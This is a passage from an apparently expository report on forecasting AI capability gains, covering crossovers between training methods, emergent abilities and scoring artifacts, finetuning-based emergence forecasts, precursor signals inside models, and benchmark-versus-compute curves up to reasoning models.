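The second factor comes from changing the training recipe without changing the architecture. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who developed the Chinchilla model, found that model size and training text should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues take the Chinchilla formula as correct and calculate how much compute the older rule wastes. By their equation, the older rule loses only about 1%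 of efficiency at 10¹⁹ FLOP, compared with the factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The two rules converge as compute approaches 10¹⁹ FLOP and then diverge, so a trend fitted to the smaller-scale results would have wrongly predicted that the gap would keep shrinking.

The extrapolated totals depend heavily on the difference between the two fitted exponents. When the researchers changed that difference by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The 95% intervals on the exponents are at most ±0.001, which would seem almost precise enough for the dating exercise above, but the researchers expect larger errors from tuning, the data and the estimated loss floor. Other studies they cite report Transformer exponents from 0.092 to 0.154, depending on the data and how they split text into tokens. Comparing both methods on the same data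 should remove much of that variation, though perhaps not all of it.

Researchers also disagree about which other gains grow with scale and how large they are. Gundlach and colleagues assign a constant factor of two to mixture-of-experts models, a widely used design that activates only part of the network for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two scaling studies in which this gain grows with compute. The gain is a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP in one study and a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other.

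### When the text runs out

The crossovers so far assume plentiful new text, but a method can also gain or lose its advantage because developers have to train on the same data repeatedly. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) shows this in models trained on images and captions. Keeping only the best 10–20% of the data worked best in the shortest training runs. In runs up to twenty times longer, the model saw the best 10% so often that it had little left to learn from it, and less selective filtering worked better. A developer who chose a filter using a short pilot run would have chosen one that was too strict for the full run.

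The most explicit formula for when one training method overtakes another covers autoregressive and masked diffusion language models. An autoregressive model, the standard kind, predicts each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides. When each model sees its training text only once, diffusion needs up to 16 times more compute to reach the same loss. But the hidden tokens differ on every pass, so a diffusion model has different tokens to predict each time it sees the same text.

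Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 models of each kind on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens, with up to 800 passes over the data. On 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes and then began to overfit, meaning that it learned details of the training text that did not help on new text. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and was still improving. From scaling laws fitted to both kinds, the researchers derived the compute at which diffusion overtakes:

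C_crit ≈ 192 × U^2.174,

where U is the number of unique tokens. For 100 million tokens this gives about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, some 16,000 times what a compute-optimal single pass over the same text would take. Doubling the amount of text raises the crossover 4.5-fold. Diffusion therefore wins only when compute is extremely abundant relative to text, and a developer who keeps finding new text can postpone the crossover indefinitely.

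The fit covers only a fourfold range of dataset size, U. For ten trillion tokens, the formula gives about 3.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, but this extrapolates to 100,000 times the size of the largest dataset in the fit. Lowering the exponent from 2.17 to 2, while keeping the value at 100 million tokens fixed, would reduce the estimate by a factor of seven. The final scaling law also fits autoregressive models less well, explaining 76% of the variation in their loss compared with 98% for diffusion models.

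The researchers tested the formula with a larger run, a diffusion model with 2.3 billion parameters trained on 500 million unique tokens. They ran out of compute and stopped after 130 passes, while the model was still improving. By the usual rule of thumb, the run had used about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a little over half of what the formula requires. The diffusion model nevertheless beat the best autoregressive model on seven of nine benchmarks. On RACE, a reading-comprehension benchmark, it scored 31% against 28%, where guessing gives 25%. This supports the claim that diffusion wins in this regime, but a single finished run cannot show how much compute diffusion needed to take the lead.

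A second group's results suggest that the formula puts the crossover too late for larger datasets. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models on 10 billion unique tokens, mostly Python code, for about 150 passes. The formula puts the crossover for that much text at about 10²⁴ FLOP, but diffusion pulled ahead within a run of about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, some 70 times less. The comparison is imperfect. The formula predicts loss on web text and lets each method use its best model size, whereas Ni and colleagues used code, measured benchmark scores and compared models of equal size. Still, a forecaster using the formula would have expected no crossover in that run.

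Ni and colleagues also found that better data delayed the crossover and larger models brought it forward. The timing differed between benchmarks too. The diffusion model took the lead early in training on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, but only near the end on HumanEval, another set of programming problems. The researchers suspect that this is because the MBPP test included three worked examples in the prompt and the HumanEval test included none. A forecast of when diffusion will overtake on coding would therefore need to specify the benchmark.

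### The established method can improve too

Both groups used training settings that earlier researchers had developed for autoregressive models. These settings are meant for a few passes over the data, not a hundred, so they did not necessarily favour the autoregressive models. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested the autoregressive model with settings suited to repetition. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters on 3 billion unique tokens for 120 passes and averaged the scores on six benchmarks.

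The standard autoregressive model scored 46.8 and the diffusion model 48.1. Two old, simple remedies for overfitting raised the autoregressive model's score above diffusion's. It scored 50.0 with stronger weight decay, which pulls the model's parameters toward zero, and 51.3 with dropout, which switches off a random 10% of the units in its feed-forward layers at each training step. An autoregressive model that had random tokens hidden from its input, as in diffusion training, scored 48.0, almost the same as diffusion. This suggests that hiding tokens at random provides most of diffusion's advantage.

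The other two groups had tried similar remedies with less success. Prabhudesai and colleagues applied dropout of 25% or more to the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and saw no improvement in loss. This is consistent with the new result, since Gao and colleagues also found that dropout in those layers did little for benchmark scores. The result from Ni and colleagues is harder to reconcile. They tested dropout from 10% upward in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 1 billion tokens, and it helped, but diffusion stayed ahead. Their model had one unique token per parameter, against five in the experiment of Gao and colleagues, so text may have been scarce enough to preserve diffusion's lead. Gao and colleagues also tuned only the autoregressive model, and diffusion might have gained from the same tuning.

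Whichever explanation is right, a forecast of a crossover has to allow for improvements to the old method. In the pilot example above, the new method was 5% worse and had an exponent advantage of 0.01, which put the crossover at 130 times the pilot compute. If a later improvement cuts the old method's reducible loss by 5% at every scale, the crossover moves to about 22,000 times the pilot compute. An improvement that would hardly be noticeable on most benchmarks would therefore delay the crossover by more than three years if compute grows fivefold a year. Developers also have more reason to look for such improvements in the method they already use.

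### Whether small experiments would have been enough

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago argue in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) that the most important advances are hard to recognise without large amounts of compute. They estimated compute-equivalent gains for seven innovations, mostly from published results, and classed four as compute-dependent, meaning that the main benefit comes at large scale. These four included the three largest gains in training, which were 20–50× for the Transformer, 7–11× for mixture-of-experts models and about 5–7× for sparse attention, which lets each token draw on only some of the earlier ones. The innovations they classed as independent of compute had gains below 2×. Henry Josephson, one of the team, went further in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), concluding that the largest advances needed large amounts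 of compute to develop and validate.

The team's own experiments give this limited support. In models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, the gain from sparse attention rose from 0.52 to 0.96. The gain from multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing part of the attention calculation, rose from 0.67 to 0.93. Both methods were harmful at the smaller size and close to neutral at the larger, as expected just before a crossover. But the reported losses don't fit these figures. At the larger size, both methods reached a lower loss than the baseline in the same number of steps, which should give a gain of at least 1 under the paper's definition. The combined gain from three supposedly compute-independent improvements also fell from 3.5 to 1.8 between the two sizes, so the classification looks less clear-cut than its labels imply.

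Critics reply that even when a method's gain depends on scale, small experiments can predict it if researchers can measure how the gain changes. A method that is 5% worse in one pilot looks like a failure, but if it was 7% worse at a tenth of the compute, its disadvantage is shrinking with scale. Josephson reports a version of this objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who adds that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though relatively few groups can run experiments at the largest scale.

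The history of the Transformer supports the critics. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that the smaller of the two original Transformers took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, compared with 7.7 × 10¹⁹ for the best earlier model, which it at least matched at translation. Forethought puts today's largest training runs at about 10²⁶ FLOP, some 30 million times as much as that first Transformer. Mixture-of-experts models also showed benefits in early, smaller versions. Multi-query attention is a poor example for either side because it is meant to make finished models faster, and it already did so in the 2019 paper that introduced it, cutting the time to generate a token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. Researchers could have calculated the memory saving for a larger model without training one. The Chicago paper itself says that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent methods in small experiments.

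Josephson answers that "small" has changed its meaning, since an experiment on hundreds of current chips is small for a leading developer but far more than an independent researcher can afford. He seems right about who can make the discoveries, but he concedes most of the critics' point by agreeing that such mid-sized experiments probably give enough signal without runs at the largest scale.

The Kaplan rule is the better evidence for the Chicago view. Kaplan and colleagues trained many small models, fitted scaling laws and extrapolated, as the critics recommend, but the resulting rule was wrong at large scale. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later studies traced the error to the small model sizes, to parameters left out of the count and to a warm-up period that was the same length in every run. More careful small experiments might have avoided these mistakes, but nobody knew in 2020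 which details would matter.

Tuning creates a similar problem for new methods. Researchers may have spent years finding good settings for the old method and only weeks on the new one, so a pilot compares both the methods and what people have learned about using them. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of SGD, which researchers long considered inherently worse than the newer algorithm Adam for training Transformers. A 2025 study found only a very small gap once SGD had the right settings. Gundlach and colleagues' own LSTM results could be skewed in the same way, since few people have studied how best to scale LSTMs.

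The argument over famous breakthroughs also has a selection effect, because every example is a method that succeeded. The examples show that small experiments could have identified the winners, but not how many failures would have looked equally promising. To estimate the false-alarm rate, researchers would have to collect methods that had a better slope in small experiments and test all of them at larger scale, including those that developers abandoned.

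Forethought argues that a better training method becomes easier to recognize as compute grows. In its example, even a badly implemented Transformer would now be perhaps 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, instead of 1,000 times, and nobody could miss the difference. Near a crossover, though, the advantage is small enough for poor tuning to hide. Developers may therefore adopt a method well after the crossover, so even an accurate crossover forecast would give only the earliest date at which switching could be worthwhile.

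## Predicting a capability from models that do not yet have it

When every available model scores at chance on a benchmark, a forecaster has only a flat line to extrapolate. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) argued that this situation is common, citing dozens of abilities that appeared only in larger models. On one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with up to about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while models with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. The paper concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

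### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the scoring often creates the jump. If a task has n steps, the model independently gets each step right with probability p, and only a fully correct answer counts, the expected score is pⁿ. The table shows what happens if the loss per step, −ln p, halves with every tenfold increase in compute, a rate invented for illustration.

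| Training compute | Accuracy per step, p | Score on a 10-step task | Score on a 30-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 50% | 0.1% | 0.0000001% |
| 10× | 71% | 3.1% | 0.003% |
| 100× | 84% | 18% | 0.55% |
| 1,000× | 92% | 42% | 7.4% |
| 10,000× | 96% | 65% | 27% |

Most of the improvement in p, the accuracy per step, happens early, while the score on the 30-step task hardly moves, and the score rises sharply only afterwards.

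Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted the wrong symbols in each answer instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, scores for the same outputs improved steadily with model size. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, they found that more than 92% of the abilities labelled emergent appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They also deliberately produced jumps in image models' scores by giving credit only when a model classified several images in a row correctly.

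A rise can also look more sudden than it is when there are large gaps between the model sizes tested. The four GPT-3 models that the team could query had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so the last step was a 26-fold increase. Researchers may also be picking out flukes. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families, which makes roughly 88,000 combinations (the paper puts it at about a million). A few of these would probably look emergent by chance.

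If this is the right explanation for a benchmark, a forecaster can measure p in small models, extrapolate it and raise it to the nth power. But the forecast is sensitive to errors in p. In the fourth row of the table, an error of two percentage points would change the forecast for the 30-step task from 7.4% to 3.8% or 14%. The formula also assumes that a model's mistakes on different steps are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. If a model got 90% of the 30-step problems entirely right and the rest entirely wrong, p and its score would both be 90%, but the formula would predict a score of 4%.

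### Counting rare successes

Marking each step is often impractical, but a forecaster can look for rare complete successes instead. Schaeffer and colleagues generated extra arithmetic problems and found that every GPT-3 model, including the smallest, scored above chance. The smaller models had appeared to fail only because the original tests had too few problems to detect their rare successes.

A model that succeeds in 0.1% of attempts, as in the first row of the table, has an 82% chance of scoring zero on a test of 200 problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem, about 20 of the 20,000 attempts would succeed. A forecaster who has measured success rates for two models can use the formula to extrapolate. The negative logarithm of the score is n times the loss per step, so it should fall as smoothly as the loss does. It is 6.9 for the 0.1% model and 3.5 for the 3.1% model,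 which has ten times the compute. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in compute, a model with 100 times more compute than the second will score 42%. If compute grows fivefold a year, this gives almost three years of warning. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu et al., 2024) presents a forecasting method based on repeated sampling.

The number of attempts needed rises quickly as tasks get longer. On the 30-step task, the second model would need about 330,000 attempts to produce ten successes, and the first would need about ten billion. The real relation may also be less regular than in the table, and two points are too few to tell.

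On multiple-choice tests, lucky guesses hide the rare questions a model can actually answer. A model that can answer 1% of four-option questions and guesses the rest will score 25.75% on average. Distinguishing that from the 25% expected from guessing alone takes roughly 13,000 questions. Measuring the probability that the model gives to the correct option is easier, and this probability should rise gradually if all-or-nothing scoring is the only reason for the jump.

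### Jumps that survive finer scoring

On some benchmarks, the probability of the correct option also starts out flat. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K and their Chinese counterparts), models of all three sizes stayed at chance until their pre-training loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Another 28 runs with smaller models and at most 500 billion tokens never got clearly above chance on those four. On MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, the probability of the correct option followed the same pattern as accuracy.

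This seems to conflict with a result from Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that LaMDA's jumps on several multiple-choice tasks vanished under the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. With four options, a model that gives each one 25% scores 0.75, while a model that puts 90% on an option picked at random averages 1.31. If the second model gradually became less confident, its score would improve smoothly from 1.31 to 0.75 while its answers remained random. In the models Du and colleagues tested, the Brier score improved before the threshold but was still no better than 0.75. They did not test LaMDA, so its smooth curves may still reflect real progress.

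Some jumps have a structural cause, so changing the scoring rule would not remove them. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a Transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures during training, although these include word length and vocabulary, which are only distantly related to task success. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. This is consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues, who claimed only that some reported abilities were mirages.

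The loss threshold is the most useful of these findings for forecasting. Scaling laws predict loss, so a forecaster who knew that an ability appears at a loss of 2.2 could calculate the compute needed to reach it. Forecasters could also train a small model for a long time to see what a larger one will do at the same loss. But they can only learn the threshold after some model has crossed it. It also depends on the training text and on how the developer splits text into tokens, so a loss of 2.2 in one company's models may correspond to a different loss in another's.

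### A threshold that moved

Chain-of-thought prompting is the best-known technique with a published scale threshold. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put eight problems with written-out solutions in the prompt, so that the model would write out its steps before answering, and tested this on models with between 350 million and 540 billion parameters. It helped only at around 100 billion parameters and above, where it more than doubled the GSM8K scores of the largest versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. The survey of emergent abilities by the same lead researcher put the threshold for math word problems at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

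Two control experiments on large models help explain why small models fail. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, or gave its reasoning after the answer, it did about as well as with no reasoning. The benefit of reasoning therefore seems to come from the content of the steps, and a model that writes bad steps gets little from them.

Du and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters on GSM8K using chain-of-thought prompts. The models began to improve at the same loss whatever their size. A forecaster in 2022 who expected step-by-step reasoning to remain limited to models of about 100 billion parameters would therefore have been wrong. Du and colleagues did not compare the chain-of-thought prompts with direct answers, so their experiment does not show exactly where the prompts start to help.

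Models trained to write out steps can be smaller still. In one case that Wei and colleagues list, finetuning (further training on examples of a task) taught LaMDA models to write intermediate results for eight-digit addition. The benefit began at 40 million parameters and 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1,500 times less compute than the threshold for prompting on word problems. Addition is a much narrower task than word problems, but the small models that Tsilivis and colleagues trained on parity also answered far more accurately when they wrote out the steps. There is therefore no single minimum size now, and tens of millions of parameters can be enough for a narrow task with the right training.

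Several changes could move a threshold like this:

- **More text per parameter.** By the usual rule of thumb, the largest GPT-3 model saw fewer than two tokens per parameter. The 6-billion-parameter model of Du and colleagues saw 500.
- **Better data or design.** A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, even though it used less training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that more code and multilingual text may have helped, but nobody separated the causes because it would have cost too much.
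- **Direct training on the behaviour.** Finetuning models to follow instructions at first helped only at about 68 billion parameters. Soon afterwards, another group got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture.

A published threshold is therefore best read as the scale that one training recipe needed at one time. Later recipes will often need less, so a forecast based on it will tend to be too late.

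A failure at one scale can also lead researchers to blame the wrong thing. GPT-3 scored at chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even at 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later scored above chance with the same basic design and about eight times the compute. GPT-3's result alone could not show whether the test needed a new method or a larger model.

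### Finetuning weaker models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, developed a way to forecast emergence while every available model still performs at chance. They found that performance on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, still jumped under a probability-based score, so a finer metric would not have been enough to forecast the jump.

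The method relies on finetuned models rising above chance at a higher loss, and so at a smaller scale, than models that see only a few examples in their prompt. With more finetuning examples, weaker models succeeded. The researchers measured how the loss at which models rise above chance changed as they reduced the number of finetuning examples, then extrapolated to the handful that fit in a prompt.

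They treat the score as flat until the loss L falls to the emergence point E, and as a straight line after that:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where B is the score before emergence and A is the slope. The emergence point depends on the number of finetuning examples, D:

E(D) = k(ln D)^α + C.

The researchers finetune many checkpoints on different amounts of data and fit A, B, k, α and C together. For illustration, suppose α is 1, k is 0.04 and C is 1.75. The capability emerges at a loss of 2.10 in models finetuned on 6,400 examples, 2.02 in those finetuned on 800 and 1.93 in those finetuned on 100. For a prompt with 5 examples, the formula gives 1.81. A developer whose best model has a loss of 1.90 would see only chance performance with prompting, but could predict that this performance will improve once the loss falls by 0.09.

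Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to checkpoints of the smallest model and predicted when each capability would emerge in the larger ones. On all four benchmarks, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of the true emergence point. (A nat is the unit of loss when loss is calculated with natural logarithms.) They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. The table converts the leads they found into months, assuming that a developer's compute grows fivefold a year.

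| Benchmark | Lead in compute | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3× | 10.9 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 3.9× | 10.1 |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3× | 6.2 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9× | 4.8 |

A fourfold lead therefore amounts to about ten months. Snell and colleagues contrast it with the thousandfold lead that OpenAI reported on a task where small models already scored above chance. That lead would amount to more than four years.

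These leads are closer to best cases than typical ones. Each is based on the earliest successful forecast, and on GSM8K the method failed once, narrowly, between two successes. The definition of success is also generous. In the paper's conversion for Meta's LLaMA 2 models, cutting the loss by 0.15 nats takes 4.6 times as many parameters, so 0.1 nats corresponds very roughly to a factor of three. The factor will be different for OpenLLaMA, but a forecast could apparently count as correct while missing by as much compute as the lead itself, though many of the forecasts were much more accurate.

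A bigger gap in the evidence is that the experiment cannot measure the false-alarm rate, because larger models had already shown emergence on all four benchmarks. A second test correctly predicted that a version of OpenLLaMA trained on different text would show emergence earlier on MMLU, but emergence was known to happen on that benchmark too.

Snell and colleagues made one forecast without knowing the answer. On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, the three LLaMA 2 models solved between 0.04% and 0.16% of problems on a single attempt. After finetuning them, Snell and colleagues predicted that the capability would emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, in models trained on the same data. Training a model in that range on the same amount of text would take 3.6 to 7.1 times the compute of the largest LLaMA 2 model, or roughly 9 to 15 months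 of compute growth. Meta released no larger LLaMA 2 model, so nobody can check the forecast. Independent tests of the method are also hard to find. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses the approach but does not test it.

For method-driven jumps, the forecast's main limitation is that it assumes the training method stays the same. It predicts when a model will succeed with a few examples in its prompt, but a developer who trains directly on similar problems can get the ability earlier, from the same models the forecaster is finetuning. The finetuned models' scores may then be a better guide to the next release than the extrapolated emergence point, because they show what today's base models can do with a better method.

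How far to trust this guide depends on whether finetuning brings out abilities the model already has or speeds up a change that more pre-training would have caused anyway. Snell and colleagues do not know which it does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that finetuning mainly strengthens mechanisms already inside the model, which would favour the first explanation. Snell and colleagues also warn that finetuning may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as those AI agents perform. Many of the benchmarks people now want to forecast test such tasks.

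### Warning signs inside a model

Even a good forecast of the scale a capability requires would leave some uncertainty about whether and when a particular training run would produce it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares models of several sizes from the open Pythia family, with ten models at each size that differ only in their random starting points. Some of the smallest models never learned a simple repetition task, while all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied from run to run. A developer who trained only one model at each size could easily misjudge the size needed.

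Howe predicted when induction heads would form in 30 small language models, with a median warning of 975 training steps. If a text contains "Marlow Finch" and later "Marlow" again, an induction head predicts "Finch". It relies on another component, the previous-token head, which records which token came before each position. The previous-token head therefore forms first, and Howe used its appearance as the warning.

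Howe used the warning sign to forecast that the ability would arrive 825 to 1,125 steps later. He fixed this rule before testing it on new runs. It was correct in 10 out of 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition in the text, and in 9 out of 10 with a new artificial language. However, the timing was fairly easy to predict even without the warning sign. In the original 30 runs, the ability always arrived between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so always predicting step 6,500 would have been wrong by at most 900 steps. Using the warning sign reduced the error to about 150 steps.

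The delay between the alarm and the ability did not stay fixed under larger changes to the training settings. Halving the learning rate or the batch size made it about 2.3 times longer. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm usually came about 84% of the way through the time the ability took to form. A rule based on this fraction passed a further blind test in all 5 runs at a new learning rate. If the same fraction held in a 90-day training run, an ability that appeared on the last day would come with about two weeks' warning, which only the developer would be able to see.

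In the artificial language that set off false alarms in all 10 runs without the ability, each word depended on the two before it, so the previous-token head formed because it helped with ordinary prediction. Early signs of copying in the model's behaviour were also unreliable on their own, setting off premature alarms in 2 of the 10 runs where the ability did form. The combined rule, which required both signs at once, gave a median warning of 1,900 steps in that language. To design it, though, Howe had to understand what each component does.

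In separate experiments on small networks that suddenly begin to generalise late in training, Howe found that the rule that best avoided false alarms under normal training gave no useful warning after he changed the training method. The change disrupted the same features that had helped the rule avoid false alarms. A monitor tuned on an old training method might therefore miss a jump caused by a new one.

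The precursor also appeared before the ability in public checkpoints from three larger model families. One OLMo-2 checkpoint had formed the previous-token head but could not yet copy. However, Howe's forecasts cover only one ability, and they rely on a precursor that researchers had already identified by studying how models acquire induction heads. For most abilities that benchmarks measure, nobody knows of an equivalent precursor, and researchers may have to look for one in models that already have the ability. A monitor based on that precursor could then warn that another model is about to gain the ability, but it would come too late to warn about the first model that did.

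## Compute, base scores and jumps in released models

People outside the AI companies can rarely run training experiments on leading models. They can instead collect benchmark scores for hundreds of finished models, plot them against training compute or release date, and extend the curve. Such curves describe ordinary progress fairly well, but they gave almost no warning of the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

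### Plotting scores against compute

GPQA Diamond is a set of PhD-level science questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) plots models' scores on it against their estimated training compute. Below 10²⁴ FLOP, most models struggled to beat guessing, and some did worse because they misunderstood the question format. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, each tenfold increase in compute added about 12 percentage points. On MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in the MATH set, a tenfold increase added about 17 points, with much more scatter.

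If compute grows fivefold a year, a gain of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute comes to about 8 points a year. Forecasters can use this rate for a model already on the rising part of the curve. Before any model had passed 10²⁴ FLOP, though, the same chart would have been flat, and they could not have used it to predict where the rise would begin.

The chart also mixes the effect of compute with that of better methods. Newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 scored higher than older ones with the same compute. The chart leaves out OpenAI's o1, the first well-known reasoning model, because Denain had no estimate of its compute.

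### The best score at a given compute

Two models with the same pre-training compute can score very differently, depending on what their developers did afterwards. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore estimated an upper limit for a given amount of pre-training compute, the score that 98% of models stay below. They used about 5,000 existing results, mainly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and tested more than 2,000 further models. They fitted an S-shaped curve for each of six benchmarks. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit was 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 54% on MATH Level 5 and 42% on GPQA.

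To test whether the limits last, each curve was fitted to models from one period and checked on models from the next. If a limit still holds, about 2% of the newer models should exceed it. On GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and two reasoning tests, the share was within two percentage points of 2%. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, too many newer models exceeded the limit. The excess was clearest among models from July to September 2024, before developers had released open reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, so something else was already raising the limit on mathematics. The limits also held for newly tested models released as late as March 2026, with MATH again the main exception.

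The GPQA limit barely moved, even though reasoning models do far better than their predecessors on GPQA Diamond. The test procedure probably explains this. The Open LLM Leaderboard scores multiple-choice tests from the probability a model gives to each listed option, so a reasoning model has no chance to reason first. Models write out a response on only two of the six benchmarks, MATH and IFEval, and those are the two whose limits moved. A forecaster who concluded from the four stable curves that new methods would not help would have been misled by the test procedure.

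Compute also adds less to these predictions than one might expect. A limit that ignored compute missed its target share by 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve.

Parameter count is an even worse guide to benchmark scores than compute. According to Zhang and colleagues, the upper limit on scores for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 over the period they studied, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Part of the rise may come from training on more text. A 13-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10²² FLOP to train on one trillion tokens and about 2 × 10²⁴ on thirty trillion. At fixed compute, the limit on MATH hardly rose except for models trained with a lot of compute.

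The gap between base models' scores and the limit might have hinted in advance at a jump in mathematics. Base models already scored close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but well below it on MATH and IFEval, so further training was adding a lot on those two. A large gap could be a sign that the next improvement in training will add more. But six benchmarks are too few to tell, and a gap appears only once some method has begun to work. Zhang and colleagues expect a new kind of training recipe to show up as a batch of models above the old limit, so their method would detect a jump only after the first models had made it.

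### Predicting a technique's gain from weaker models

In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, came closer to forecasting a method-driven jump. They used other benchmark scores as the input instead of compute. Their method has three steps:

1. Take the scores of 77 base models on eight standard benchmarks and compress them into three numbers per model. These capture about 97% of the differences between models, and the first, roughly a measure of general capability, captures most of that.
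2. Fit an S-shaped curve from the three numbers to the score on the benchmark of interest.
3. Convert the result into the compute that a model from Meta's Llama-2 family would need to do equally well.

Within a family of models, the first number rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the rate differs a lot between families. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.52 in the Llama-2 family and 0.13 in the older OPT family. A single line relating the number to compute across all families therefore fits badly, so scores on standard benchmarks can be a better input than compute.

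The team fitted the curves to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones. On multiplying two-digit numbers, one of the abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, the typical error was about 10 percentage points, compared with 35 for a curve based on compute. On unscrambling words, the typical error was 6 points, compared with 11. The team published its formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions held up well, which is true of few studies in this field that tested predictions fixed in advance.

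Ruan and colleagues then tested whether results from weak models can predict how much a technique will help strong ones. Using models no stronger than about 8 × 10²² FLOP, they fitted one curve to GSM8K scores with ordinary prompts and another to scores with chain-of-thought prompts. The table gives values calculated from their two formulas.

| Llama-2-equivalent compute | Ordinary prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
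|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| 10²³ FLOP | 7% | 19% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 18% | 64% |

At the cutoff, chain-of-thought prompting added about 10 points. The curves implied that it would add 46 points at 10²⁴ FLOP, and the stronger models' scores roughly matched this. If compute grows fivefold a year, a twelvefold lead in compute equals about a year and a half of growth. A forecaster who knew about the technique and had tried it on small models could therefore have foreseen most of the jump.

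The test was retrospective, since chain-of-thought prompting was two years old and the stronger models already existed. The technique was already helping at the cutoff, so the result shows that the size of a gain can be predicted once it has begun, which is easier than predicting when it will begin. Ruan and colleagues studied only prompting and simple ways of combining answers. They left further training and heavy inference compute, which reasoning models combine, to future work.

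### What the compute trend missed about reasoning models

OpenAI built o1 by training a model to reason step by step, partly with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research institute, thinks o1 took less than 20% more training compute than the corresponding model without this training, which was probably GPT-4o. On Denain's slopes, 20% more compute corresponds to a gain of about 1 point on GPQA Diamond and 1.3 points on MATH Level 5, so someone who knew o1's exact training compute would still have predicted almost no change in its scores.

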